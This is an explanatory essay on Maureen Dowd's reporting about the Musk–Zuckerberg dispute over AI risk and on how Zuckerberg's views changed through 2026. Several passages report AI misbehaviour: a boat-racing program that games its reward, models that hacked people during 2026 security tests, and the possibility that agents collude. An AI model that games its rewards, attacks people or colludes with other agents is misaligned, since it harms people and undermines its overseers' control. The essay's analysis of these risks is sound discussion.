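# Maureen Dowd's reporting on Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the fear of AI

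## What did Maureen Dowd report about Zuckerberg and Musk?

Maureen Dowd is an American journalist who has written an opinion column for the New York Times since 1995. In March 2017, Vanity Fair published online her long article "Elon Musk's Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse" (the Vanity Fair article). It profiles Elon Musk and surveys what other technology leaders thought about artificial intelligence (AI), with Mark Zuckerberg appearing as a leading optimist. This account relies on other writers' reports about the article and on Dowd's own columns, not on the article's text.

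In early 2017 Musk ran the electric car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He had also co-founded OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, because he worried about where AI might lead. Zuckerberg ran Facebook, the social network he had founded, which had its own AI laboratory, FAIR. Quartz's *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg can't agree on what AI is* pointed out that both men funded AI research and stood to profit from it, Zuckerberg through his social network and Musk through self-driving cars.

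Some terms first, since the two men often used the same word for different things. Narrow AI is a system built for one kind of task, such as recognising faces or playing chess. Schilling, in *Elon Musk Fires Back at Harvard Psychologist Steven Pinker*, gives humbler examples, such as the software that deploys an airbag in a crash or turns off a dryer once the clothes are dry. Some of these programs get better at their task with practice, but they cannot swap it for a different goal. General AI is a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. (The word now has a political use as well. At a White House lunch on 29 September 2026, with Musk and Zuckerberg among the guests, President Trump declared "Super Intelligence" the new name for all AI, as Strange (2026), in *Bend the Knee*, reported.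 The older meaning applies here.)

Musk had called AI the "biggest existential threat" to humankind. An existential threat is one that could kill everyone or permanently end humanity's prospects. A world war from which civilisation recovered would not qualify, however many people it killed.

### The Vanity Fair article

Newser's *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over* (2017) briefly summarizes much of Dowd's reporting on Musk. Dowd wrote that Musk wanted a settlement on Mars partly as a "bolt-hole" in case AI turned on humanity. He had invested in DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, to keep a "wary eye" on its work rather than to get rich. He feared that Larry Page, who ran Google's parent company Alphabet, might produce "something evil by accident". Dowd also reported that critics called Musk a "drama queen" and suspected that his alarm served his brand. His biographer, Ashlee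 Vance, thought the alarm was sincere and told her that when Musk plays the scenario out in his head, "it doesn't end well for people".

About Zuckerberg the digest is thin. Dowd had him "throwing shade" at Musk, slang for a sly public insult, over these fears.

It is unclear whether Dowd interviewed Zuckerberg. She reprinted the profile in *Notorious*, her 2025 collection of celebrity portraits. According to the Kirkus Reviews review of the book, she chatted with Zuckerberg for the profile and his butler, Jarvis, served her lunch. Jarvis is a computer program, so the reviewer either got at least the lunch wrong or took a joke literally. Neither Newser nor the other reports from 2017 mention a conversation with Zuckerberg. The interview may well have taken place, but the review is weak evidence for it.

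Early readers valued the article for showing who believed what. Clancy (2017), in *Why Elon Musk Worries About Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that it was ostensibly about Musk but did a "masterful job" of showing where the enthusiasts stood. One of them was Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who predicts a merger of people and machines, and even he told Dowd that promise and peril were "deeply intertwined". Clancy found Musk himself less persuasive. She noted that Tesla's cars depend on machine learning, and that Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who had just left the Chinese company Baidu, had hinted to Dowd that Musk saw the money in AI. Clancy concluded that it hardly mattered whether Musk's fear was real, because he was getting people to think. That seems too quick. His sincerity wouldn't settle whether he was right about AI, but the public was relying on his judgment, so it matters whether he was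 giving it honestly.

The collection brought a second round of reviews. Niall O'Dowd, the founder of IrishCentral and plainly an admirer, called the Musk profile the best essay explaining AI he had seen. Samuel L. Leiter found Musk's remarks unsettling, partly because he talked so casually about threats to everyone's existence. Kirkus Reviews was cooler and observed that Dowd mostly does not challenge her sources directly. That matters to anyone who wants to know whether Zuckerberg or Musk was right, because Dowd recorded what powerful people believed and what their critics thought of them but did not set out to test the beliefs.

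### Is Jarvis AI?

One exchange in the article did have some substance, and it concerned a light switch. Zuckerberg used to set himself a personal challenge each year, and for 2016 it was to build an assistant for his home. He called it Jarvis, after the one in the *Iron Man* films. *Zuckerberg builds software butler for his home* (2016), a December news report, describes an application he could use from his phone or computer to control lights, temperature, music, security and appliances. It could recognise faces at the front door, let in expected guests and announce their arrival. It could also fire T-shirts from a cannon in the closet, according to the German broadcaster DW.

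Musk was unimpressed, telling Dowd, "I wouldn't call it AI to have your household functions automated." He said that turning on lights and setting the temperature did not qualify.

Zuckerberg had called it "a simple AI" in the note that announced it, which Dwell's *Mark Zuckerberg Introduces His Smart Butler, Jarvis, to the World* quotes at length. To see how both men could have a point, follow one spoken request through the house. Quartz sets out the steps:

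1. A speech-recognition algorithm turns the sound of Zuckerberg's voice into text.
2. A separate algorithm reads the text and works out what it asks for.
3. That result sets off another piece of code, which turns on the light.

In a passage that Dice (2016) quotes, Zuckerberg explained that for the second step, the program at first looked for keywords such as "bedroom", "lights" and "on". He then found that the family said "family room" and "living room" for the same place, so he had to build a way to teach the program synonyms and new concepts.

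Steps 1 and 2 use neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. Step 3 is ordinary home automation. Quartz calls Zuckerberg a "generalist", for whom any system that understands a command and carries it out counts as AI, however it is built. It calls Musk a "literalist", who wants one system that takes in the request, understands it and acts, whereas Jarvis was several programs in a row. The closest thing to Musk's standard at the time was what engineers call an end-to-end model. Quartz's example is a 2016 paper from the chip maker Nvidia, in which a single neural network learned to steer a car from video of people driving.

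By his own standard, Musk should not have called Teslas AI, because they used dedicated networks for vision and so were not end-to-end either. Templeton, in *Elon Musk Says Mark Zuckerberg's Jarvis A.I. Isn't A.I*, accused him of hypocrisy on slightly different grounds, using learning as the test. Jarvis adapted to the wishes and habits of the people in the house without anyone reprogramming it each time, so it was AI by the definition Musk had used until then. Templeton suspected that Musk only meant Jarvis wasn't very *impressive* AI.

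That reading is probably right, and there is little to dispute, because nobody had claimed that Jarvis was general AI. Jarvis was several narrow AI programs with some plain automation at the end. Zuckerberg wrote that everything he had built used "variants of the same fundamental pattern recognition techniques", and SiliconANGLE (2016) quotes his admission that "we are still far off from understanding how learning works".

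The word "AI" still affected what people took as evidence. Someone who hears it and thinks of a program that has to learn what a family room is will find talk of extinction absurd. But Musk was talking about systems that did not yet exist, and a thermostat that works well is no evidence of whether those would be dangerous. The technology has also changed since then. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes "general-purpose AI" that can handle many kinds of task, including producing text and audio and performing actions on a computer. One such system could carry out most of the steps from hearing a spoken command to operating a switch, so Musk's objection to Jarvis would not apply to a home assistant built on it.

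### Where Dowd stood

Dowd was never neutral about AI, though her target changed. In *Silicon Valley Sharknado*, published in July 2014, Dowd (2014) wrote that she was free to worry about "rampaging robots". She cited Musk, who had just told the television channel CNBC that he invested in AI companies to "keep an eye" on them in case of "scary outcomes". The column, which does not mention Zuckerberg, contrasted Musk with the optimists. Kurzweil was aiming for machines that matched human intelligence by 2029. Sergey Brin, Google's other founder, said people should presume that machines would someday "reason, think and do things better than we can". Page looked forward to a "time of abundance" and was calm about lost jobs, since most people had once been farmers.

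The column is half comic, but it turns serious with Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who rejected the premise that Musk and the optimists shared. Lanier told Dowd that nobody knew how to build a machine that thinks, and that what companies had built was "a giant mash-up of real brains". Translation software, for instance, matches phrases written by human translators, who aren't paid for them. Dowd ended by siding with Lanier and casting Silicon Valley as the shark, and in 2014 she was at least as worried about the companies as about the robots.

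By September 2017 Dowd had picked a winner in the public quarrel between Zuckerberg and Musk. In July Musk had tweeted that Zuckerberg's understanding of AI was "limited" (Samuelson, 2017, *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*). Facebook was also in trouble. Zuckerberg had said he would give Congress more than 3,000 advertisements with links to Russia, ten months after calling it "a pretty crazy idea" that fake news had swayed the presidential election. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Facebook let advertisers target people interested in topics such as "Jew hater". Sheryl Sandberg, the company's chief operating officer, apologised and said: "We never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way."

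In *Prospect of President Zuckerberg is very scary*, Dowd called Sandberg's admission "game, set and match" for Musk. Zuckerberg had mocked Musk's pleas for safeguards as "hysterical".

That conclusion doesn't follow if it is about machines getting out of control. Bengio and colleagues distinguish malicious use, where people turn a system to harmful ends, from loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop the system. They name three conditions for loss of control: the system has the capabilities to undermine human control, it tends to use them that way, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. Facebook's advertising tool met none of these conditions, since it did what its customers asked. When the scandal broke, Sandberg promised to fix the tool, and nobody doubted that she could.

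Dowd comes close to a better version of her argument when she writes that Facebook and Google were naive or greedy to think that a vague code of conduct was enough. Read this way, the scandal is decent evidence for Musk's call for outside rules, but has no bearing on his prediction of rogue machines. The people who built the tool failed to foresee an ugly use of it and learned of the problem from journalists. Zuckerberg's confidence had also just proved misplaced on a related subject, which is some reason, though not a strong one, to discount it on AI. A person can misjudge how propagandists will use an advertising system and still be right that machines won't escape. But foresight matters more with loss of control, because there may be no chance to apologise and repair the damage afterwards.

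Like Dowd, Musk did not keep the different dangers of AI separate. In the same column, she quoted a remark he had made to her for the Vanity Fair article, that it is "great when the emperor is Marcus Aurelius", who was known for wisdom, and "not so great" when it is Caligula, who was known for cruelty. Leiter takes the remark to be about the person in charge. On that reading, Musk was worried about who controls a powerful technology, which assumes that somebody does. His other warnings in the column involve different dangers. He told state governors about robots "going down the street killing people", which sounds like loss of control, and then shared a story about hackers who use AI as a weapon, which is misuse.

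Dowd continued to cite Musk for years. In December 2023, she argued that no one should want Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to have a sunny disposition, and quoted Musk's latest warning that "the apocalypse could come along at any moment" (Dowd, 2023).

Dowd turned against Musk in 2025. *Maureen Dowd* (Tony, 2025), a post on a university blog, reprints her January column, in which she recalled that some of the "tech gods" she met on her 2017 reporting trip were buoyant about AI and some were wary. She now described Musk and Zuckerberg as part of the same crowd courting Trump. In February she hailed an imaginary "President Trump Bot, engineered by Elon Musk". *Maureen Dowd on Trump and Musk* (Tony, 2025) reprints that column.

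Dowd's sharpest attack came that autumn and was aimed at the "companions" in Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company. For *If you're not worried about AI, time to take another look*, Dowd (2025) tried these companions, including Ani, a flirtatious anime figure in a corset who gradually undresses as the user spends more time with her. Dowd predicted that such characters would draw people, especially lonely young men, further into their screens. The evidence so far is milder than her prediction. Bengio and colleagues report that companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show patterns of greater loneliness and less social contact.

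The rest of the column is about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone and want treaties to stop it. When Dowd met Yudkowsky in 2017, he was studying how to make an AI want to keep its off switch. He now thought far more drastic measures were necessary, and she agreed that there was cause for alarm. But she no longer counted Musk among the people warning about AI. She wrote that entrepreneurs who once worried about AI without a kill switch, "including Musk and Sam Altman", were racing ahead and wanted to be, in Yudkowsky's words, "the God Emperor of the Earth".

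## What happened at the 2014 dinner and in the July 2017 exchange?

Zuckerberg and Musk argued about AI face to face more than two years before the Vanity Fair article came out. The details come from Cade Metz's 2018 New York Times report, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*.

### The Palo Alto dinner

In 2014 Musk was warning about AI on television and Twitter. That August he recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Zuckerberg thought this was alarmist and invited Musk to dinner on 19 November at his home in Palo Alto, California. Two top researchers from Facebook's new AI laboratory and two other Facebook executives joined them.

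Over dinner, the Facebook side tried to persuade Musk that he was wrong, but he didn't change his mind. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," he told the table, according to Yann LeCun, who led the laboratory and was one of the two researchers.

Little else is known about the Palo Alto dinner, because neither Musk nor Zuckerberg would discuss it in detail with Metz. Metz does not report which arguments the Facebook side used, how Musk answered them or what Zuckerberg contributed, and he does not name the other three guests. He does summarize Musk's fear that machines smarter than people could turn against them, but he is describing Musk's general position, not what Musk said that evening.

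Musk's one recorded line depends on the memory of LeCun, who worked for Zuckerberg, disagreed with Musk and was recalling a conversation from more than three years earlier. Still, the line matches what Musk was telling the public in 2014, and LeCun had nothing obvious to gain by making an opponent sound sincere. The line also counts a little against the critics who told Dowd that Musk's alarm was good for his brand, since he held to it in private among people who thought he was wrong. The evening can't have gone too badly, because Musk phoned LeCun a few weeks later for help with recruiting.

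Metz deserves credit for first reporting the dinner. In June 2018, more than a year after the Vanity Fair article, he wrote that the dinner "has not been reported before", and no known independent account of that article credits Dowd with the story. Metz and Dowd also wrote for the same newspaper, where a colleague could easily have corrected him. Musk had tweeted in July 2017 that he had talked to Zuckerberg about AI. He may have meant the dinner, but he didn't say so, and the two could have discussed AI at other times.

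Musk was no less worried about AI by January 2017, when he and LeCun attended a private meeting on the subject at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risks, had organised it. A moderator asked nine panellists in turn whether superintelligence was possible, and all said yes except Musk, who said "No". The audience laughed because they knew what he really thought. He later said the choice was between superintelligence and "civilization ending".

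The two men also had a sore point unrelated to AI. In 2016 a SpaceX rocket exploded on its launchpad in Florida, destroying a satellite that Facebook wanted for spreading internet access in Africa. Zuckerberg was "deeply disappointed", according to TechCentral.

### Musk and the governors, 15 July 2017

The July 2017 exchange began with Musk's appearance at the National Governors Association's summer meeting in Providence, Rhode Island. The Associated Press describes a question-and-answer session that covered solar energy, space travel and self-driving cars as well as AI, though many reports call it a speech. Before asking for government regulation of AI, Musk asked some of the governors to get rid of state laws that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers.

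Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, grinned as he asked Musk whether robots would take everyone's jobs. Musk replied seriously that robots would do "everything better than us", according to WNCW's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017). He then raised a greater worry, calling AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization".

In *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, Morris (2017) found Musk "unusually subdued". Musk told the governors that he had access to the most advanced AI, which they had no way to check, and that people should be "really concerned about it".

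Musk argued that people would not know how to react to AI until they saw something like robots "going down the street killing people", because the threat seemed "ethereal", and that by then it would be too late to regulate. He wasn't predicting that the danger would take this form.

He also gave the governors a more careful example. *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* (Vanian, 2017) compares it to one that Musk had used in a Werner Herzog documentary. In the film, an investment fund tells an AI to maximise the value of its portfolio. The AI works out that the best way to do so is to bet against consumer companies, buy shares in defence companies and start a war. Nobody at the fund wants a war, but the system pursues its goal without the limits that its owners took for granted. Vanian nevertheless presents this as AI "used unethically".

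### Zuckerberg's answer, 23 July

Eight days later, on a Sunday afternoon, Zuckerberg broadcast himself on Facebook Live smoking brisket and ribs in his backyard. He took questions from viewers for more than an hour. One viewer had watched "a recent interview with Elon Musk" in which Musk said his greatest fear for the future was AI, and asked what Zuckerberg thought about AI and how it could affect the world. Zuckerberg read the question out loud, as Clifford reported in *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg*.

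IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg calls Elon Musk's 'doomsday' warnings about artificial intelligence 'irresponsible'* has the fullest record of Zuckerberg's answer. "I have pretty strong opinions on this," he began. He said he was an optimist in general and "really optimistic" about AI. He said he did not understand "naysayers" who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and he called their talk "really negative" and, in some ways, "pretty irresponsible".

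After mentioning medicine and safer cars, Zuckerberg conceded that people can use any technology for good or bad and that its builders "need to be careful". He then said it was "really questionable" to argue for slower development. He said that anyone who argued against AI was arguing against cars that don't crash and better diagnosis for the sick, and that he didn't see how people could do that "in good conscience". Axios (2017) also quotes his forecast that AI would bring many improvements to people's lives within five to ten years.

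Vanian noted that Zuckerberg's answer did not single out Musk. But Zuckerberg had just read Musk's name aloud, so few viewers can have thought he meant anyone else.

It is less clear that Zuckerberg was answering Musk's proposal, which was for early regulation. He criticised people who wanted to slow AI down or who argued "against AI", which is a different position, even if regulation might slow some work. TechCentral, carrying a Bloomberg report, said the question was about Musk's calls for regulation, but the question as Clifford quotes it does not mention regulation. Zuckerberg may have been responding only to the idea that AI is frightening.

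(The Bloomberg report also puts the broadcast on Monday. Zuckerberg's own post, which The Next Web's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk says Zuckerberg’s understanding of AI is ‘limited’* (2017) reproduces, has the date Sunday, 23 July.)

### The tweet and the prize, 25 July

Within days, the video had drawn nearly six million views and more than 250,000 comments, according to the International Business Times. Early on Tuesday, 25 July, a Twitter user's link to a business journal's story, posted with the words "Zuckerberg blasts @elonmusk warnings", drew a reply from Musk: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited."

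Metz reproduces the tweet with a 3:07 a.m. timestamp. City AM's *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk are embroiled in a geeky spat* places it late on Tuesday night, which can't be right because Samuelson had already written about it that morning.

Musk did not explain what Zuckerberg had failed to understand. When another user suggested writing a blog post with strong arguments to win over sceptics, Musk answered, "Movie on the subject coming soon…"

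That evening Zuckerberg wrote a post praising Facebook's AI researchers, who had won an award for a paper at a "top computer vision conference". Computer vision is the branch of AI that interprets images. He wrote that one reason for his optimism was that advances in basic research "improve systems across so many different fields". He did not mention Musk. Vanian took the award as a hint that Zuckerberg's understanding was not so limited after all. The timing makes that plausible, but a chief executive would have reason to announce an award anyway.

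Zuckerberg's retort was weak. The prize honoured the researchers' work on recognising images, which is narrow AI, and Facebook could excel at that even if Zuckerberg was wrong about superintelligence. But Musk's tweet contained no argument for him to answer.

In a Facebook comment quoted by City AM, LeCun wrote that people in the field agreed on short-term and medium-term questions and that their disputes were mostly about "rather philosophical issues". He said almost everyone he knew thought it "either crazy or hugely premature" to call for regulation because superintelligent AI might soon take over the world. He compared such regulation to setting up the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air safety regulator, in 1870, three decades before anyone flew a controllable aeroplane.

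LeCun's comparison is about timing. It doesn't show that superintelligence would be safe, just as the absence of aeroplanes in 1870 didn't show that flying would be safe. It also assumes that regulators can learn as they go. Aviation regulators could study one crash and prevent the next because no single crash threatened everyone, but Musk had told the governors that AI might not allow this. The two sides therefore disagreed in July 2017 about whether there would be time to act once the danger was visible, but neither Zuckerberg nor Musk raised this with the other in public that week.

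### Did the Vanity Fair article cause the quarrel?

Dowd had reported the disagreement four months earlier, including Musk's put-down of Jarvis, but contemporary reports trace the July quarrel to the governors' meeting. Fortune (2017) linked Zuckerberg's criticism to Musk's remarks there. So did *Musk dismisses Zuckerberg’s understanding of AI threat as “limited”* (2017), a news item based on a report in The Verge, which dated "the beef (such as it is)" from that event. Lui (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’*, wrote that the viewer was asking about Musk's comments from earlier that month. None of the three reports cites the Vanity Fair article as a cause.

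The viewer's wording also supports this, because someone who had "watched" an interview was not talking about a magazine profile. The interview was most likely the session with Sandoval, though the viewer did not identify it.

One possible trace of Dowd's article appears in *Elon Musk*, an item for Newser in which Gastaldo (2017) wrote that Zuckerberg had "thrown shade" at Musk before. Dowd had used the same slang, and Newser had summarised her article in March, so someone there may have remembered it, but the expression is common and proves very little. A stranger's question during a barbecue immediately prompted the quarrel, and the Vanity Fair article is best seen as background.

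### From disagreement to feud

The news agency AFP reported in *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* (2017) that the debate had "turned personal", and both men's remarks support that description. Zuckerberg had questioned his opponents' consciences, and Musk had questioned Zuckerberg's competence.

Other coverage was more playful. Samuelson opened with "Popcorn, please." City AM depicted the two men in opposite corners of a boxing ring and let readers vote on who would win a fight, with AI as the third choice.

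Nextgov's *Why Zuckerberg and Musk Are Fighting About the Robot Future* (2017), an article from The Atlantic, dismissed the argument as a cover for the two men "protecting their personal brands". Keiran Harris answered this kind of explanation in Quillette's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, and the Importance of Taking AI Risks Seriously* (2017). He wrote that if Musk were only promoting himself, that would show he was flawed but reveal "absolutely nothing" about AI safety. Similarly, Zuckerberg's motives would not show whether his optimism was justified.

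Harris was more worried by journalists who treated the subject as a joke about killer robots. He explained that the serious concern is indifference. A person who swats a mosquito at dinner doesn't hate it, and a superintelligence might care as little about people. But he went too far in claiming that Musk and other serious thinkers are "never talking about cartoonish killer robots". Musk had given the governors that picture, though only to make a point about how slowly people react, and headline writers were likely to use it.

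The coverage also turned into a dispute over credentials. Gastaldo mentioned that the founding director of a leading AI laboratory at MIT had called Musk's own understanding limited. Vanian quoted Pedro Domingos, a professor of machine learning, who complained that experts had tried and failed to "educate" Musk. Such testimony is good evidence of what AI systems could do in 2017 but weaker evidence of what later ones would do, since experts had recently misjudged even the near future. In January 2016, Google's DeepMind revealed a program that had beaten a professional player at the board game Go. Two weeks earlier, Metz reports, LeCun had said that such a machine was unlikely to exist.

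Some people in the field belonged to neither Musk's camp nor Zuckerberg's. City AM listed Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, among those who shared Musk's concerns. However, Hassabis told Metz a year later that he found both men's views extreme. He did not think the threat had arrived, but he wanted researchers to prepare for it while things were calm.

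## Why did Zuckerberg reject warnings of AI doom, and does he still?

Zuckerberg still rejects warnings of doom, but most of his reasons have changed. In 2016 and 2017 he argued that machines serve people by default, that nobody was close to understanding intelligence, and that alarm could delay life-saving technology. By 2026 he expected superintelligence within a few years and accepted that people could lose control of it. In response, he now proposes giving everyone their own superintelligence.

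### "Unless we really mess something up"

In February 2016 Mathias Döpfner, who runs the German publisher Axel Springer, interviewed Zuckerberg for the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag*. According to Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg said that machines serve people by default and should go on doing so "unless we really mess something up". He thought they would overtake people only if people programmed them to. He argued that chess computers are strong because people designed them to be, not because they just learned it.

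Dowd later quoted the word "hysterical" against Zuckerberg, probably from this interview. Business Insider paraphrased him as placing Musk's reaction "a little more on the hysterical side", and Fox Business' *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks Elon Musk is Wrong on AI* shortened this to "hysterical".

Chess was a weak example even then. A few weeks earlier DeepMind had revealed AlphaGo, the Go program that LeCun had thought unlikely to exist. Metz reports that its designers programmed it to learn but did not write its moves, some of which baffled human experts. In December 2017 DeepMind did the same for chess with AlphaZero, which started with only the rules, practised against itself and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs.

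Still, AlphaGo won at Go, as its makers wanted. Metz also describes a boat-racing program that is a better test of Zuckerberg's argument. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different moves and repeats the ones that earn a reward. The reward was the game's score, and the game gave points for hitting targets along the course. A human player would assume the aim was to finish the race, but the program learned to collect points by spinning in circles, while crashing into stone walls and ramming other boats.

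The learning procedure had not malfunctioned, but the researchers at OpenAI had measured something slightly different from what they cared about. Zuckerberg could fairly reply that this counts as messing something up, but that would make his exception much bigger than it sounds, because skilled people with good intentions can make this kind of mistake without noticing. They can easily see a boat going in circles and fix the reward, but they may miss misbehaviour that looks like success.

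More capable systems have since done worse things than ramming boats. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic, another AI company, hacked people and organisations during routine security tests, according to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. The companies did not intend the models to attack anyone, so Zuckerberg's exception no longer looks like a remote possibility.

### Does anyone need to understand intelligence?

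Also in February 2016, at a phone industry trade fair, Zuckerberg said that "we're nowhere near understanding how intelligence actually works". TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg on AI* (2016) presented this as a reason not to panic yet. Zuckerberg explained that most AI relied on pattern recognition, which could keep a car in its lane or diagnose skin cancer.

This was a fair description of AI in 2016, but it is a reason for calm only if people have to understand intelligence before they can build it. Building neural networks doesn't require that understanding. Engineers choose a network's structure and its training examples. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the network until its answers improve, and nobody has to know what rules the network ends up following.

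Zuckerberg himself gave the best evidence for this. In April 2018 he told Congress that many of Facebook's AI systems "make decisions in ways that people don't really understand", and he called this a central question for the next decade. Facebook was using those systems anyway. If companies can build powerful systems without understanding them, that is a reason to worry, because such systems are harder to predict and correct.

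The gap has since become much more striking. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, that he had made with the company's model Claude. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta (the name of Facebook's parent company since 2021), wrote that the proof came "with the help of an alien mind that we don't understand".

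### The cost of delay

In the July 2017 exchange, Zuckerberg argued that some people would die waiting for safer cars and better diagnosis. He forecast many improvements within five to ten years, a period that ends in July 2027.

The forecast has held up fairly well. Waymo, Google's sister company, runs taxis without drivers in several American cities, though most people still drive themselves. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) estimated that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo's own researchers wrote the study, and it covers only that company's cars in a few places.

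The medical evidence comes from a randomised trial in Sweden, where more than 105,000 women had breast screening either with AI support or in the ordinary way. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* that screening with AI found 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. This is the sort of progress Zuckerberg had in mind, although finding more cancers does not automatically save more lives.

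The warnings did not necessarily endanger these improvements, which came even though Musk and others kept warning throughout those years. The taxis and the screening software are also narrow AI, so a government could restrict work on superintelligence without affecting either. Zuckerberg's argument is strong against slowing down all AI, but Musk had not asked the governors to do that.

The argument against slowing AI is stronger in one respect than it was in 2017, because general-purpose models have begun to make discoveries themselves. A slowdown aimed only at the most advanced systems could therefore also delay useful science.

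### Superintelligence for everyone

By July 2025 Zuckerberg no longer treated superintelligence as remote. In Meta's letter *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), he wrote that the rest of the decade would probably determine whether the technology gave individuals more power or made much of society redundant.

A year later, Zuckerberg launched a campaign to promote optimism about AI. Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) describes its video advertisement, which includes the line "Call us optimists, call us dreamers." Days later, he told the New York Times that the talk from many rival laboratories was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that the debate needed more realism (Knapp, *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*, 2026). The same week, he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the question was not whether superintelligence would exist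 but who would have access to it, a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026).

Zuckerberg makes his full argument in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he signed on 10 August 2026. He begins with alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. He writes that people want different and often conflicting things, so no single superintelligence could be good to everyone. If there were only one, whoever controlled it would dominate everyone else, and if nobody controlled it, the AI itself would dominate. He therefore wants everyone to have a superintelligent agent that pursues its owner's goals, so that competing interests keep one another in check.

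He illustrates this with lawyers. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong. He expects that if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side can often afford much better lawyers. He makes the same argument about computer security and thinks widely shared AI would help defenders repair every system.

Zuckerberg is right that people disagree about values and that a monopoly on superintelligence would be dangerous. But alignment involves both deciding whose goals an AI should serve and getting it to serve anyone's goals reliably, and he concentrates on the first problem. The boat-racing program illustrates the second, since the people who trained it agreed on what they wanted and got something else. Giving each person an agent with that fault would not produce a balance of power among people, because the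 agents would not be acting for them.

Zuckerberg answers that people won't adopt agents they can't trust. If billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, he reasons, then developers will have solved alignment with individuals' interests. This is the weakest step in the essay, because people often adopt products whose faults they can't see. Facebook already had an enormous audience when journalists found that its advertising tool offered "Jew hater" as a category.

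Competition may also restrain agents less than he assumes. He expects them to keep one another in check as rivals do in an economy, but rivals sometimes collude, and agents might too.

Another concern is who would control all these personal agents. Yank-Jacobs (2026) notes in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* that Meta is one of five companies that together own two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta cannot see a user's information, and he is giving Meta's independent directors power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models. These are real limits, but a person whose agent runs on Meta's machines still depends on Meta, and Zuckerberg acknowledges that he controls the company.

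### Newton's objection and what Zuckerberg concedes

Casey Newton, a technology journalist, replied to the essay in Platformer. His main objection is that Zuckerberg treats AI safety as a question of how to distribute power, when the more urgent question is whether people can control the systems. Newton compares superintelligence to the dragons in a television series, where the family that owned them used some caution and nobody proposed giving every person a dragon "in the name of safety".

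Newton also complains that Zuckerberg never explains how his plan would deal with a disaster that leaves no chance to learn and try again, such as an engineered pandemic. On biological weapons, Zuckerberg wants governments to control dangerous materials and speed up the approval of treatments. He admits that there are few precedents for judging how likely an attack is, and says society should adjust its approach if harmful examples appear. That is sensible for frequent, small harms, but the first engineered pandemic could already be catastrophic.

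Newton and Zuckerberg both have interests at stake. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of Meta. He also notes that Zuckerberg's proposals, which include faster approval for data centres and looser limits on training data, would help Meta's business. Fox Business made a similar point in 2016, writing that regulators were the last thing Facebook needed.

Zuckerberg's essay has a section on existential risk and another on keeping control of superintelligence, so Newton goes too far when he suggests that Zuckerberg sees no danger of losing control. Zuckerberg lists computer attacks, biological weapons, surveillance and lost jobs among the risks, and writes that AI could gain enough power to put humanity "in peril". In 2017 he said he did not understand people who talked about such scenarios.

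He concedes that an AI system capable of recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement it makes to itself helps it make the next, could conceivably learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. It might then overpower everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computing power. He proposes that companies devote the "significant majority" of their computing power to goals set by people, and only enough to self-improvement to stay competitive.

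Reserving most of the world's computing power for people protects them only if they quickly get the same improvements as a self-improving AI system. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power, and people direct 90 of them while a self-improving system gets 10. If that system becomes 100 times as efficient, its 10 units do the work of 1,000, about eleven times as much as everyone else's 90. Even with only 1 unit, it would be slightly ahead, by 100 to 99. Zuckerberg says that companies copy one another's innovations within months, but a system this far ahead might not leave people that much time, or let them copy it.

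He adds that laboratories should watch such a system's objectives and coordinate if they see any sign of harmful behaviour. Companies would therefore act together only after evidence of danger appeared, which Musk had warned the governors in 2017 would be too late.

### Slowing down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on companies and countries to coordinate a slowdown. Altman and Musk supported him, but Zuckerberg declined. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes him as saying that every laboratory has the "responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace. He said companies also face "significant liability" if their models cause harm.

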